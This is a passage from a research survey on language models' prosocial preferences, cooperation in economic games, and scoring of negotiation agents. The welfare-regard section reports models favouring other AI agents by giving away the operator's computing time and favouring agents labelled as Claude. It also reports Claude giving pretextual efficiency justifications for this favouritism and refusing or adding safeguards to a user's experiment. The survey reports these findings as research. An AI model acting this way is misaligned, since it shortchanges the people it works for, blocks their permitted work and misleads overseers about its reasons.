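Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, tested this objection directly. They gave three recent models (Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B) fifteen choice tests, including slider-type allocations and budgets with different prices of giving. The same models also played three games with a partner:

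- a public goods game
- a collective-risk game, in which both players may lose money if they contribute too little together
- a game about harvesting a shared resource that can collapse

The prompt included the rule that the partner followed, so the models didn't have to guess what the partner would do. Each model played every game 1,400 times, for one to five rounds, across 500 scenarios.

The researchers then fitted one utility function to the tests and to each game:

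material weight × [(1 − *a*) × own payoff + *a* × partner's payoff] − inequality weight × payoff gap + environmental weight × environmental outcome

The share *a* corresponds to *w* = *a* ÷ (1 − *a*). The fit also estimates how often a model chooses at random, how far ahead it plans and whether it tends to repeat itself, so that a careless or short-sighted choice is less likely to be mistaken for a selfish one.

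When the models had no instructions about what to value, *a* was about 0.5 in the choice tests and close to 0 in all three games. By the first measure they counted their partner's payoff as equal to their own, and by the second they hardly counted it at all:

| Players | Choices | Fitted *w* |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4 (Mei and colleagues) | six games, 30 times per role | 1 |
| People (Mei and colleagues) | the same games | 0.67 |
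| People (*Inferring Hidden Motives*) | choices affecting another person | 0.11 |
| Gemma (*Decision and Gender Biases in Large Language Models*) | ultimatum game | 1.18 ahead, −0.31 behind |
| Gemma 4, Muse Glimmer, Qwen 3.8 (Abels and colleagues) | fifteen choice tests | about 1 |
| The same three models (Abels and colleagues) | three games, 1,400 times each | about 0 |

The gap was still there in the final round, when there was nothing left to plan for, so poor planning can't explain all of it. The behaviour in the games doesn't look like noise either, since a model fitted to one game predicted choices in the others fairly well. The weight on inequality was near zero in both settings. This conflicts with the strong inequality aversion Cook and colleagues found, perhaps because equal splits in dictator games drove their estimates, or because the models differ.

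These results come from three medium-sized models and a single wording of each game, and Abels and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. The results are still a good reason not to use the weight a model gives others' payoffs in allocation tests to predict its strategic behaviour.

Saponara and colleagues reached a similar result with eight models, again including Gemma 4 31B. They compared slider scores with play in the Centipede Game, in which two players take turns deciding whether to stop or pass. The pot starts at 40 and grows by 40 each turn, and whoever stops takes three quarters of it. If the other player will stop on the next turn, passing is the best choice only for a player who puts a weight above 0.2 on the other's payoff on the first turn, rising to 0.69 by the fifth. A higher weight should therefore mean more passing. On average, the researchers detected no link between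 a model's own slider score and its play.

The scores were also unstable. Listing the nine options in reverse order lowered them on average, although the payments were the same. GPT-5.4 went from self-interested to prosocial when prompted to predict a participant's choice instead of making its own.

### Playing a prosocial person on request

Saponara and colleagues then gave each model the slider choices of real participants and told it to act accordingly. They used 56 profiles, weighted by how common each was among the people who had played the game. This reduced the average error in matching human play by 25% in a version where both players get nothing if nobody stops, and by 36% in a version that ends with an equal split. But the models had started far from human play. In the first version, an agent that flipped a coin at every turn was still closer to people than six of the eight models.

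Older models could do something similar. In *Using Large Language Models to Simulate Human Behavioural Experiments* (Slumbers, Leibo and Janssen, 2025), Gemini 1.5 Flash played settlers on Mars who must maintain shared infrastructure. Players with cooperative character traits devoted 40.8 blocks of time to it, compared with 8.3 for players with selfish traits.

A model that can act as either a prosocial or an individualistic person has learned how such people behave, but we can infer little from this about what it does when nobody assigns it a role. Saponara and colleagues found that default behaviour differed even between neighbouring versions of one product. In the version of the game with the equal split, GPT-5.1 always passed, while GPT-5.4, released less than six months later, stopped from the third turn on.

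Instructions, by contrast, had a large effect. Abels and colleagues wrote personas in plain language, much as a user might. In the games, the average *a* was 0.05 for models told to care only about their own money and 0.93 for models told to care only about their partner's. Anyone who deploys such a model can probably change the weight it gives to others' payoffs far more with a sentence in the prompt than by choosing a different model.

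### Welfare regard between models

Cassel, Azarbal and Soligo (2026), in *Welfare Regard in Multi-Agent Systems*, studied models at work instead of in games. They define welfare regard as a tendency to take into account, for the subjects' own sake, the good or harm one may do to "potential welfare subjects". A welfare subject is a being whose life can go well or badly for it. Here the potential subjects are other AI models, and whether those have any welfare is contested.

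The researchers tested five models (GPT-5.5, Kimi K3, Grok 4.3, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8) in seven settings, most of them with real files and working tools:

| Role | Situation | What counts as regard |
|---|---|---|
| Manager | a subagent gets hostile comments on its code | comforting it, or reporting the reviewer |
| Coworker (computing queue) | another agent can't run its jobs | pausing or cancelling one's own jobs |
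| Coworker (procurement) | another agent needs resources | giving it some |
| Coworker (software testing) | agents share limited capacity | giving some up |
| Peer | another agent is stuck on a difficult proof | comforting it or offering help |
| Researcher | a user wants an experiment that might be bad for a model | raising concerns, refusing or adding safeguards |
| Monitor | one agent is abusive to another | intervening |

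Averaged over all settings, Claude showed regard 38% of the time and the other four models 27% to 32%. Kimi came second and GPT last. (The researchers belong to Anthropic, which makes Claude, or to its fellows programme.)

The models' ranking changed a great deal from one setting to the next. Claude comforted its subagent most often, but Grok gave up the most places in the computing queue, followed by GPT and then a group that included Claude. Grok almost never comforted anyone, and GPT was also more inclined to share resources than to console. A model gives up almost nothing by offering kind words, so the overall score doesn't measure how much weight it puts on others' welfare. The queue is much closer to the games above, because giving up a place sets back the model's own task. The five models were only 17 percentage points apart in that setting.

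When acting as a researcher, Claude voiced concern about the experiment 45% of the time and took a protective step 56% of the time, such as giving the tested model a way to quit an impossible task. Gemini almost never did either. In one experiment, Claude took protective steps 51% of the time when the user gave no reason for the work, and 98% of the time when the user described it as research on AI welfare.

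### Who the other is, and what helping costs

Claude showed regard for other Claude models 48% of the time and for other recipients 36% of the time. Gemini also favoured its own family, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than it treated other recipients.

To find out what drives Claude's preference, Cassel and colleagues switched the recipients' labels in the procurement setting. Claude gave resources to GPT-5.5 in 51% of trials when it was labeled Opus 4.8, but to Opus 4.8 in only 15% when it was labeled GPT-5.5. The recipient's actual identity made no significant difference. Because Claude's sharing depended on the label, a single weight for "others" would not describe it. Claude rarely acknowledged the preference. It usually justified sharing with a recipient labeled as Claude by calling it efficient, and refusing other recipients by saying it needed to focus on its own task.

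Claude was sometimes less willing to help when helping left more of its other work undone. In a version of the monitor setting, the researchers told it how many other conversations would go unreviewed if it stepped in, from none to 200. The number affected Claude's choice in only three of the six conversations. In those three, it always intervened when the number was below three and did so less often as the number rose, as one would expect from a player that gives others' payoffs a positive but limited weight. Leaving conversations unreviewed was also a loss to the agents in them, so Claude was weighing some recipients against others as well as against its own work.

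In a test with scripted messages, Claude could either continue its task or abandon it to help a peer. It kept working when the peer expressed moderate distress or less, and almost always helped when the distress was high. When acting as a researcher, it voiced more concern about models with more parameters (a rank correlation of 0.86 across 66 open models).

Cassel and colleagues stress that they measure only *apparent* welfare regard. A model that shares resources may do so as a step towards a larger goal, and one that adds safeguards may be avoiding anything that resembles harm, regardless of who would be harmed. The behaviour could also be an extension of ordinary helpfulness. The researchers also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness, is good for models too.

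In the software-testing setting, Claude's role mattered more than who the recipient was. Claude nearly always gave up capacity when its role included deciding how to share it among all the agents, but almost never when its role was to look after one service. In these settings Claude was giving away its operator's computing time, so generosity towards another agent left the person it was working for with less. None of these studies measures how much weight a model gives to others' payoffs in allocation tests and then tests the same model negotiating for a real user. The nearest comparisons, between allocation tests and games, suggest that this weight would be a poor guide to how the model negotiates.

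## Do language models choose what is best for the group when it costs them?

In Prisoner's Dilemmas written as realistic stories, Claude Opus 4.5 chose mutual cooperation in 98% of cases and Grok 4.1 Fast in 2%. When Cobben and colleagues showed only the payoffs, both models always defected. A model's cooperation score therefore depends heavily on how researchers present the game, and it can be hard to tell what the score measures.

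### How GT-HarmBench works

Cobben and colleagues started from the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of ways AI could do harm. They had GPT-5.1 go through 1,612 entries and pick out those where several parties' choices affect one another. It found 604 and matched each to about three of six types of game. For each match, GPT-5.1 wrote a story from each player's point of view and assigned payoffs between −10 and 10. It then graded the 1,816 resulting scenarios, and the researchers kept the 1,535 that scored well for realism and for fitting the intended game.

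GPT-5.1 is also one of the 15 models tested, so the researchers' other checks matter. A program confirmed that the payoffs were in the right order in all but five scenarios. Two people sorted 30 of the stories into game types without seeing the payoffs and gave the same answer for 26.

In the test, a model reads each side of a story separately and picks an action for each. The main score, utilitarian accuracy, is the share of scenarios in which the two choices produce the highest total payoff. A model choosing at random would score 25% in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because both choices have to be cooperative. Scoring by the minimum payoff or the Nash product instead would change little.

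| Utilitarian accuracy (%) | Prisoner's Dilemma | Chicken | Battle of the Sexes | Stag Hunt | Coordination | All games |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98 | 92 | 68 | 70 | 91 | 87 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 84 | 87 | 44 | 84 | 78 | 81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 75 | 90 | 66 | 72 | 92 | 79 |
| GPT-4o | 79 | 88 | 45 | 72 | 66 | 76 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 77 | 71 | 37 | 79 | 73 | 72 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 66 | 89 | 48 | 39 | 81 | 67 |
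| GPT-5.1 | 44 | 89 | 54 | 55 | 84 | 64 |
| GPT-5.2 | 59 | 91 | 40 | 31 | 81 | 63 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 18 | 91 | 57 | 85 | 89 | 63 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 49 | 66 | 23 | 64 | 85 | 59 |
| Qwen3 8B | 27 | 36 | 40 | 85 | 67 | 48 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 79 | 57 | 31 | 92 | 46 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8 | 87 | 50 | 26 | 85 | 46 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 2 | 54 | 50 | 20 | 88 | 35 |
| Qwen3 30B | 13 | 44 | 28 | 38 | 50 | 33 |
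| **Average** | **47** | **77** | **47** | **57** | **80** | **61** |

In a Battle of the Sexes, both players want to make the same choice but disagree about which choice is better. The table leaves out the 28 No Conflict scenarios, in which one option is best for everybody. Nearly every model scored 100% on them.

On average, the models missed the group's best outcome in 39% of scenarios, but many of these misses have nothing to do with selfishness. If we multiply each game's failure rate by its number of scenarios, the Prisoner's Dilemma accounts for about 44% of the misses. Another 23% come from the Stag Hunt, where a player may just doubt that the other will cooperate. In a Battle of the Sexes, two players who can't talk may miss the best outcome because both insist on their own favourite or both give way.

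The Prisoner's Dilemma scenarios are the best evidence on whether models cooperate against their own interest. Mutual cooperation gives the highest total in all 490 of them, so a player with a welfare weight of 1 would always cooperate with another player who cooperates. The model cooperated on both sides of the story in 47% of cases and defected on both in 32%. In most of the rest, it cooperated on one side and defected on the other, so roughly 57% of individual choices were cooperative.

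The differences between models don't seem to come from how well they understand the games. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4.1 Fast each named the right type of game about 91% of the time, yet they scored 75% and 2% in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The scores are fairly stable across repeated runs. When the researchers ran 13 of the models five times on a subset of the scenarios, 92% of the answers matched the model's most common one. But the scores depend a good deal on the partner. Claude Opus 4.5 was the best partner for 12 of the 15 models, but its own score in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell by 44 points when it played against others.

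### Who pays, and who else is affected?

The models made no sacrifice themselves in these stories. Cobben and colleagues describe the models' role as advisory. The model recommends an action to somebody else, such as a defence minister or a company's head of security, who would bear any loss from cooperating.

The stories also involve people whose interests aren't scored. In one story, two psychiatrists run the same drug trial at different hospitals, and each must decide whether to respect informed consent or pressure patients to sign. Only the psychiatrists have payoffs. A model that protects the patients is scored as cooperating with the other psychiatrist, even if the other psychiatrist's payoff played no part in its choice. So we can't use these scores to estimate how much weight a model gives the other player's payoff.

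The models' written reasoning fits this interpretation. Cobben and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5.5 label 12,255 pieces of reasoning from four models. When the outcome was best for the group, the reasoning was 27 percentage points less likely to focus on maximising the model's own payoff. It was 21 points more likely to mention total welfare, 13 points more likely to mention fairness and 10 points more likely to mention AI safety. Two human experts labelled a sample of 60 and found differences in the same directions, but none of one expert's differences were statistically significant.

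This comparison pools models with very different scores, so it may partly reflect one model, Claude Opus 4.5, which cooperates most and writes most about total welfare. Knowing the game theory didn't prevent cooperation. Claude Sonnet 4.5 referred to dominant strategies and equilibria more than the other three models did, but still reached mutual cooperation in three quarters of the Prisoner's Dilemmas.

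### Adding promises, contracts and advice

The researchers then added a few sentences to each story to see whether they could improve the outcome. There were five kinds of addition, each in four wordings, and six models read them:

- **Message:** the other side says that it will cooperate.
- **Contract:** a binding agreement commits the other side to cooperating.
- **Penalties:** both sides face fines if they don't cooperate.
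- **Payment:** the other side offers money in return for cooperation.
- **Mediator:** a respected independent expert recommends cooperating.

Before the additions, the six models reached the group's best outcome 62% of the time on average. All five additions helped, with gains ranging from 3 points for contracts to 31 for the mediator. Among the models, DeepSeek V3.2 gained the most, also 31 points, and GPT-5 Mini gained only 4.

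The mediator result is less impressive than it looks, because the models may just be deferring to advice. The added text tells the model which action to take and says that an expert recommends it, but it doesn't change any payoffs. It isn't surprising that contracts achieved little, since they bind only the other side. Defecting is still a selfish player's best choice in a Prisoner's Dilemma.

In Chicken, contracts and messages backfired, raising crashes from 6% of scenarios to 38% with contracts and 26% with messages. Each player learned that the other would swerve, so they often drove straight ahead. A self-interested player would do the same after hearing such a promise, so reassurance can be dangerous in this type of game.

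### Why do the same models defect when they see only numbers?

The recent models that Tewolde and colleagues tested always defected in one-shot dilemmas. But their study differs from GT-HarmBench in ways that could matter. They gave the models explicit payoffs, told them to maximise their own points, and tested a different set of models.

The choice of models can't explain much of the gap, because Cobben and colleagues got a similar result with their own models. They showed 14 of these models the same 490 Prisoner's Dilemmas as bare payoff tables, with actions labelled only "A" and "B". Twelve, including Claude Opus 4.5, never reached mutual cooperation. Llama 3.3 70B reached it 8% of the time and GPT-4o 29%. GPT-4o's two choices were both to defect about as often as they were both to cooperate, which is roughly what coin flips would produce.

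Numbers alone don't seem to be the main cause. When the researchers kept the stories and added the payoffs, utilitarian accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma and Chicken fell by 10.6 points on average. Some models, including the GPT-5 family and Gemini 3 Flash, fell by 15 to 30 points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 hardly changed, but its accuracy in the Prisoner's Dilemma fell from 75% to zero when it was given only the payoff tables, without the stories, so for that model at least, the drop came from losing the story.

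Without the story, the models scored 18 points higher in the Coordination scenarios and about the same in Chicken, where a self-interested player also has good reason to swerve. They scored 23 points lower in the Battle of the Sexes, perhaps because a bare table gives them fewer hints about which outcome to settle on. The bare tables, as Cobben and colleagues describe them, contain only payoffs and labels. Given only these, most of the models behave as though they were playing for their own points, so they apparently don't need an instruction to be selfish before they defect.

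Models also cooperate in some repeated games that have no story. In Affonso's ten-round games, Gemini 3 Pro cooperated in 56% of all rounds but, unlike Claude Opus 4.6, never in the final round, which suggests that it was cooperating to keep the other player cooperative. That fits its 9% in the one-shot stories. GPT-5 Nano cooperated in only 1.5% of Affonso's rounds but reached mutual cooperation in 49% of the stories. A ranking of models in one of these formats would therefore poorly predict their ranking in another.

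### Does reasoning turn models into free riders?

Early studies tended to blame bad outcomes on a lack of ability. In GovSim, a fishery simulation that Piatti and colleagues published in 2024, models shared a resource that could run out. Smaller models used it up despite good intentions, according to the summary in *Corrupted by Reasoning*. In 2025, two studies found signs that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem at length before answering, cooperate less, although the earlier explanation might lead one to expect more cooperation from better models.

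In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models*, Li and Shirado (2025) began with a one-shot public goods game for four players. The pot is doubled, so contributing is the best choice at any welfare weight above 1/3. GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. It contributed in fewer than 40% of trials when it had to work through the decision in five or six steps, and in 33% when it had to use 15 steps. Asking it to reconsider its first answer had a similar effect.

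They then compared four pairs of models, with 100 trials per game:

| Without reasoning → with reasoning | Cooperates in Prisoner's Dilemma | Contributes to public good | Share given away in dictator game |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o → o1 | 95% → 16% | 96% → 20% | 50% → 42% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash → Flash Thinking | 96% → 3% | 100% → 2% | 47% → 30% |
| DeepSeek V3 → R1 | 3% → 0% | 23% → 0% | 49% → 28% |
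| Claude 3.7 Sonnet → with extended thinking | 100% → 96% | 99% → 93% | 41% → 32% |

In a repeated version, o1 earned more than GPT-4o within mixed groups, because it contributed less and still shared in GPT-4o's contributions. But GPT-4o gradually contributed less too, and groups with more copies of o1 earned less overall. After ten rounds, groups of only GPT-4o had earned an average of 3,932 points, compared with 740 for groups of only o1.

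The game in *Corrupted by Reasoning* gives players a way to enforce cooperation. Seven copies of a model play 15 rounds and each receive 20 tokens per round. Before contributing, each copy joins one of two groups. Only one group lets its members pay to reward or punish each other. The prompt doesn't mention a goal. If everybody joins the group with sanctions, each player earns 52 tokens a round when all contribute everything and 40 when nobody contributes.

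Llama 3.3 70B contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. The other three conventional models contributed about 14 or 15. The reasoning model o1-mini contributed 5.4, and 69% of the time it gave five tokens or fewer. To enforce cooperation, every model rewarded more than it punished, the opposite of what people did.

These results don't isolate the effect of reasoning, because GPT-4o and o1 differ in their training as well as in how long they reason. The cleanest comparison in the table is between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking off and the same model with it on. Turning it on lowered cooperation by only 4 to 6 points. GPT-4o's step-by-step results also come from a single model, but GPT-4o wrote the steps itself, and in one example the last step was to "ensure self-interest". The steps may have changed its goal as well as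 how deeply it reasoned.

*Corrupted by Reasoning* contains some evidence in the other direction. The researchers ran o3-mini at low, medium and high reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose with effort, from 9.3 to 11.1 to 12.6 tokens. This evidence is weak because the high setting had only one run, and nearly 30% of the contributions in that run were five tokens or fewer.

Newer studies don't show that reasoning consistently reduces cooperation either. Affonso found that a model's developer explains more of the variation in cooperation than its reasoning ability does. Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated 28.5% of the time and its thinking version 26.5%. Tewolde and colleagues found that the recent models they tested defected in bare one-shot games with or without reasoning, so there may have been little cooperation for reasoning to reduce. Claude Opus 4.5 reached its 98% in GT-HarmBench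 with reasoning turned on.

Reasoning may instead make models respond more to the details of a game. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026), the choices of three reasoning models, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 and GPT-5.2, depended more on the partner's strategy than the choices of non-reasoning models. The reasoning models also always cooperated in a game where cooperating was best for themselves as well, while the non-reasoning models sometimes didn't.

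When a model answers without reasoning, whether it cooperates can be close to arbitrary. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds a model could see. In one dilemma, Llama 4 Scout without reasoning cooperated 100% of the time when it saw no past rounds, 0.2% with one, 99% with three and 0% with five. It's hard to see a disposition to cooperate or defect in this pattern.

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) tests agents that lose nothing by helping others. The reasoning model o3 still withheld help, and its private notes contained 373 uses of terms such as "leverage" and "bargaining position". A player that cares only about its own payoff would have no reason to refuse, unless it expected to get something in return for its help later. GPT-4.1 mini also had poor results, but these came from a lack of competence, as it almost never refused to help.

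### Changing the units

Multiplying every payoff in a game by the same positive number should not change a player's choice. If the payoffs are ten times larger, a player who cooperates gives up ten times as much and the other player gains ten times as much, so cooperation becomes the best choice at the same welfare weight.

In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) tested whether models choose what is best for the group when it is worse for themselves. Two copies of a model played a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma set in a criminal interrogation, with instructions to keep their own total penalty low. The penalties were 0, 2, 6 and 10, multiplied by one of ten factors between 0.01 and 1,000. The main analysis covers 10,000 games in five languages (the published data include 12,000).

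| Model | Lowest cooperation rate at any scale | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 37% | 45% |
| Qwen3 235B | 40% | 49% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68% | 87% |
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 44% | 68% |
| Grok 4.20 | 27% | 91% |

All five models changed their behaviour by more than chance would explain. Grok mostly defected when the penalties were tiny and mostly cooperated when they were larger. GPT moved in the same direction, while Qwen cooperated slightly less as penalties grew. Some of these changes cancel out in the average across models, which varied by only 15 points. Most of the change happened at or below the original scale, so fractions may partly explain it.

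Grok and GPT cooperated least at the smallest scales. This counts against one possible defense of the models, that they value cooperation itself by an amount that doesn't grow with the penalties. Such a value would matter most when little else was at stake, so cooperation should have been highest at those scales.

Han and colleagues also told each player either "You are cooperative" or "You are selfish". At the two smallest scales, all five models cooperated *more* when told they were selfish. At larger scales this reversed for Claude and Gemini and disappeared for GPT, but Qwen and Grok still cooperated more with the selfish prompt. The setting may have caused confusion, since a "cooperative" suspect could be one who cooperates with the police, but that wouldn't explain why the effect depends on the size of the penalties.

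Within each model, the effect of scale also differed by a factor of about two across languages. The Arabic and Chinese prompts told players to maximise a reward even though the numbers were penalties, so the differences can't be attributed to language alone.

Unlike a tit-for-tat player, all five models were influenced more by their own previous move than by their partner's, which raises doubts about what looks like reciprocity. Qwen was less likely to cooperate after its partner had cooperated. A high cooperation rate over ten rounds may partly reflect the model repeating its first move.

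### Do models adapt, or follow a habit?

*Cooperation Without Adaptation* (Huynh, Pham and colleagues, 2026) describes a test designed to separate habits from responses to the situation. Six players start with 40 units each. In each of ten rounds, each player puts 0, 2 or 4 units into a shared pool. If the pool reaches 120, everybody keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, a catastrophe wipes out all savings with a known probability.

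If every player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player keeps 36 units on average when the risk is 10%, but only 4 when it is 90%. The group should therefore contribute nothing when the risk is below 50%, and exactly 120 units when it is above.

Four of the five models contributed about the same at every risk above zero, usually close to the equal share. For risks a little below 50%, concern for others could explain this. Suppose the risk is 30% and a player expects the other five to contribute 20 units each. Contributing nothing would raise its own expected payoff by 8 units and lower the others' by 30 in total, so it should contribute if its welfare weight is above about 0.27. Everybody then ends up with 20 units instead of the 28 they could have expected if nobody had contributed. Like Ana and Ben on the farther roads, they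 are stuck in a bad equilibrium because they care about each other. But at a risk of 10%, the required weight is 1.6, so a player would have to value the others' payoffs more than its own. Strong risk aversion is another possible explanation.

Neither explanation works when the risk is zero. Contributions then protect nothing and help nobody, yet four of the five models still made them:

| Model | Units contributed at zero risk | The same, when told that only its own payoff matters | Games reaching the target, all risk levels | Share of best possible payoff lost |
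|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 20.0 | 1.4 | 100% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.0 | 0.2 | 70% | 25% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.9 | 0.3 | 98% | 26% |
| Qwen3 235B | 18.0 | 4.8 | 2% | 57% |
| Grok 4.20 | 37.4 | 36.7 | 100% | 80% |

The original prompt called the pool a "climate account" and said that the group "must" reach its target. More neutral wording made little difference in most cases. Telling models that only their own payoff mattered changed the results much more, as the table shows. But even with that instruction, Claude and Gemini contributed their full equal share at a risk of 10%. Only GPT-5.6 Luna contributed little at low risk and its equal share at high risk.

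When the researchers asked in separate calls whether contributing or keeping everything would earn more on average, Claude, Gemini and GPT mostly answered correctly. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions stayed almost the same.

Success rates also don't measure waste, which can be large. Grok's groups reached the target in every game, but they kept contributing long after the pool was full and ended with an expected 5 units per player, when the best possible average was 25.5. Qwen's groups contributed steadily for nine rounds and then nearly all stopped, so they missed a target they would have reached with one more round of their usual contributions.

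### Scripted partners and the survival of the stingy

Huynh and colleagues then placed each model with five scripted partners that either contributed a fixed 0, 2 or 4 units or copied the group's average. The models reacted to these partners. For four of the five models, the type of partner explained 69% to 92% of the variation in contributions, while the risk and its interaction with partner type explained at most 5%.

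The models seldom responded in the best way, though. If the partners never contribute, the group cannot reach the target, and if they always contribute 4, they reach it without the player's help. A player should keep everything in both cases, but no model did so consistently. Models played exactly optimally in 186 of 1,000 games, and in all 186 the best response was to contribute the equal share.

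The models didn't know that their partners were scripted, so they might have made some early contributions to test how their partners would behave. That can't explain contributions made once the pool was full or could no longer be filled. After that point, Claude and Gemini contributed almost nothing, and GPT contributed nothing. Qwen and Grok kept contributing, and Grok gave 16 units per game when its partners had already filled the pool. The models weren't shown the running total, so Qwen and Grok may have failed to add it up.

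A group that splits the target exactly equally can fail when one member contributes less than its share. Six copies of Gemini always reached the target in these tests, but when one copy of Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games. Qwen usually skipped the last round, and the others had not contributed extra to make up for it. Groups of Claude or Grok contributed more than necessary, so they could still reach the target without Qwen's last contribution.

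The researchers used the results of these mixed games to simulate what would happen if agents copied whichever model earned more. Within any one group, the player who contributes least always earns the most, unless the catastrophe is certain to leave everybody with nothing. When the population was just six agents, all playing together, they therefore tended to copy Qwen. At a risk of 90%, the resulting populations reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for a model picked at random.

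In a population of 30, playing in randomly drawn groups of six, imitation favoured Gemini at moderate and high risk. An agent in this population also competes with members of other groups, so it can lose out by causing its own group to fail. At low risk, Qwen won in both populations. These results show that the same cooperative habit can die out or take over, depending on whom an agent plays and whose earnings its own are compared with. However, the outcomes changed when selection was weak or when the researchers removed one of the models, so they don't predict which model would spread in a real market.

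## How should a bargaining agent be scored, and how well do current models bargain?

In most of the games discussed so far, players choose from a fixed list of moves. Negotiators can also create new options by adding terms to a deal. An agent can therefore do well by claiming a larger share of a deal's value or by increasing that value. Many tests measure only one of these.

### Creating value and claiming it

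Suppose a buyer values a good at 100, and supplying it costs the seller 60. If they trade, they gain a total of 40, called the surplus. The price only determines how they divide it, like the trustee's decision in the trust game. At a price of 85, the buyer gains 15 and the seller gains 25.

The seller can also deliver quickly, which is worth 30 to the buyer and costs the seller 10. With fast delivery, the surplus is 60. At a price of 95, the buyer gains 130 − 95 = 35 and the seller still gains 95 − 70 = 25. A researcher who scores only the seller would rate the two deals equally, although the first produces 20 less surplus.

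Negotiation researchers call bargaining *distributive* when it is over a single price and *integrative* when the parties can gain by trading one term against another. At any price between 95 and 115, both parties do better with fast delivery than they did in the first deal, so leaving it out isn't like defecting in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Even two players with a welfare weight of 0 should include it. If they don't, they may have failed to discover what the other side wants. The buyer may also have kept quiet to get a better price, since a seller who learns that delivery is worth 30 to the buyer can charge more for it.

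### What each score rewards

The common scores rate four possible deals in this example quite differently:

| Price and delivery | Buyer's gain | Seller's gain | Seller's share of surplus | Joint efficiency | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85, standard | 15 | 25 | 62.5% | 67% | 375 |
| 95, fast | 35 | 25 | 42% | 100% | 875 |
| 100, fast | 30 | 30 | 50% | 100% | 900 |
| 125, fast | 5 | 55 | 92% | 100% | 275 |

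The agreement rate is the share of negotiations that end in a deal. It counts all four deals as equally good, and would count a price of 140 as a success even though the buyer would lose money.

The share of surplus measures how much of the total gain from a deal an agent claims. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) defines it using each side's reservation price, the worst price that side would accept. If the buyer's is *b*, the seller's is *s* and they agree on *p*, the buyer's share is (*b* − *p*) ÷ (*b* − *s*) and the seller's is (*p* − *s*) ÷ (*b* − *s*). This works well when price is the only term. When there are more terms, an agent's share can fall because it created value. For example, when the seller adds fast delivery at a price of 95, its gain stays the same but its share falls from 62.5% to 42%. Dividing by the largest possible surplus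 (60) fixes this, because the seller then scores 42% in both deals.

Joint efficiency is the surplus the parties achieve divided by the largest possible surplus. The score rises when they find the extra 20, regardless of who gets it.

A related measure is a deal's distance from the Pareto frontier, which is the set of all Pareto-efficient outcomes. In this example the parties can divide the gains freely by changing the price, so the frontier is every deal in which the gains add up to 60, and the distance measures the same thing as joint efficiency. The two measures can differ if the parties can't pay each other. The three deals near the start of this report, with payoffs of (10, 1), (6, 3) and (4, 4), are all on the frontier, but their joint efficiency is 100%, 82% and 73%.

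The Nash product rewards an even division as well as a large surplus, so it ranks the lopsided deal at 125 below even the wasteful one at 85. It is highest for fast delivery at a price of 100, which is therefore the Nash bargaining solution. Nash derived this solution in 1950 from four conditions (axioms) on any rule for choosing a deal:

- The deal is Pareto-efficient.
- If the two parties' positions are interchangeable, they gain equally.
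- Measuring one party's payoffs in different units, or from a different zero, doesn't change the deal.
- Removing options that the parties wouldn't have chosen doesn't change the deal either.

We can show that these conditions select the deal with the highest product of gains by rescaling the gains so that this deal gives each party 1. If the parties can also use lotteries to choose between deals, no deal can give them more than 2 in total, because mixing a little of such a deal with the original would produce a higher product. If every pair of gains adding up to 2 or less were available, the problem would be symmetric, and the first two conditions would select (1, 1). The fourth condition lets us remove the deals that aren't available without changing this choice, and the third lets us undo the rescaling.

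The fourth condition is the most disputed. In 1975, Ehud Kalai and Meir Smorodinsky replaced it and derived a different rule, which gives each party the same fraction of the most it could have gained.

The Nash solution depends on what each party could get elsewhere, so it isn't a standard of fairness in the everyday sense. If another customer would give the seller a gain of 20, the solution gives the seller that 20 plus half of the remaining 40, which means a price of 110. A researcher who wrongly assumes that neither party has an alternative would call this deal unfair to the buyer.

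### When some of the parties can leave

With three or more parties, a deal is stable only if no group of them could also do better by leaving and making their own. Suppose three firms can earn 90 together, but each would earn nothing alone. If any two can earn 60 without the third, an equal split is stable, because each pair already gets 60. If any two can earn 80, no split is stable. Each pair would have to receive at least 80, which adds up to 240 across the three pairs. That total counts every firm twice, so the firms would need 120 between them, and they have only 90.

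The core is the set of splits from which no group can gain by leaving. In these splits, the members of every coalition *C* together receive at least *v*(*C*), the amount *C* can earn by itself. In the first case the core contains only the equal split, and in the second it is empty.

The Shapley value instead pays each party its average contribution. Imagine the firms joining one at a time, in every possible order, and record how much each adds on arrival:

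Shapley value of *i* = average over all orders of [*v*(those before *i*, plus *i*) − *v*(those before *i*)]

If a pair earns 60, the first firm to arrive adds nothing, the second adds 60 and the third adds 30, for an average of 30. If a pair earns 80, the firms add 0, 80 and 10, and the average is again 30. The Shapley value gives each firm an equal share in both cases, even though any two firms in the second case would earn more by leaving.

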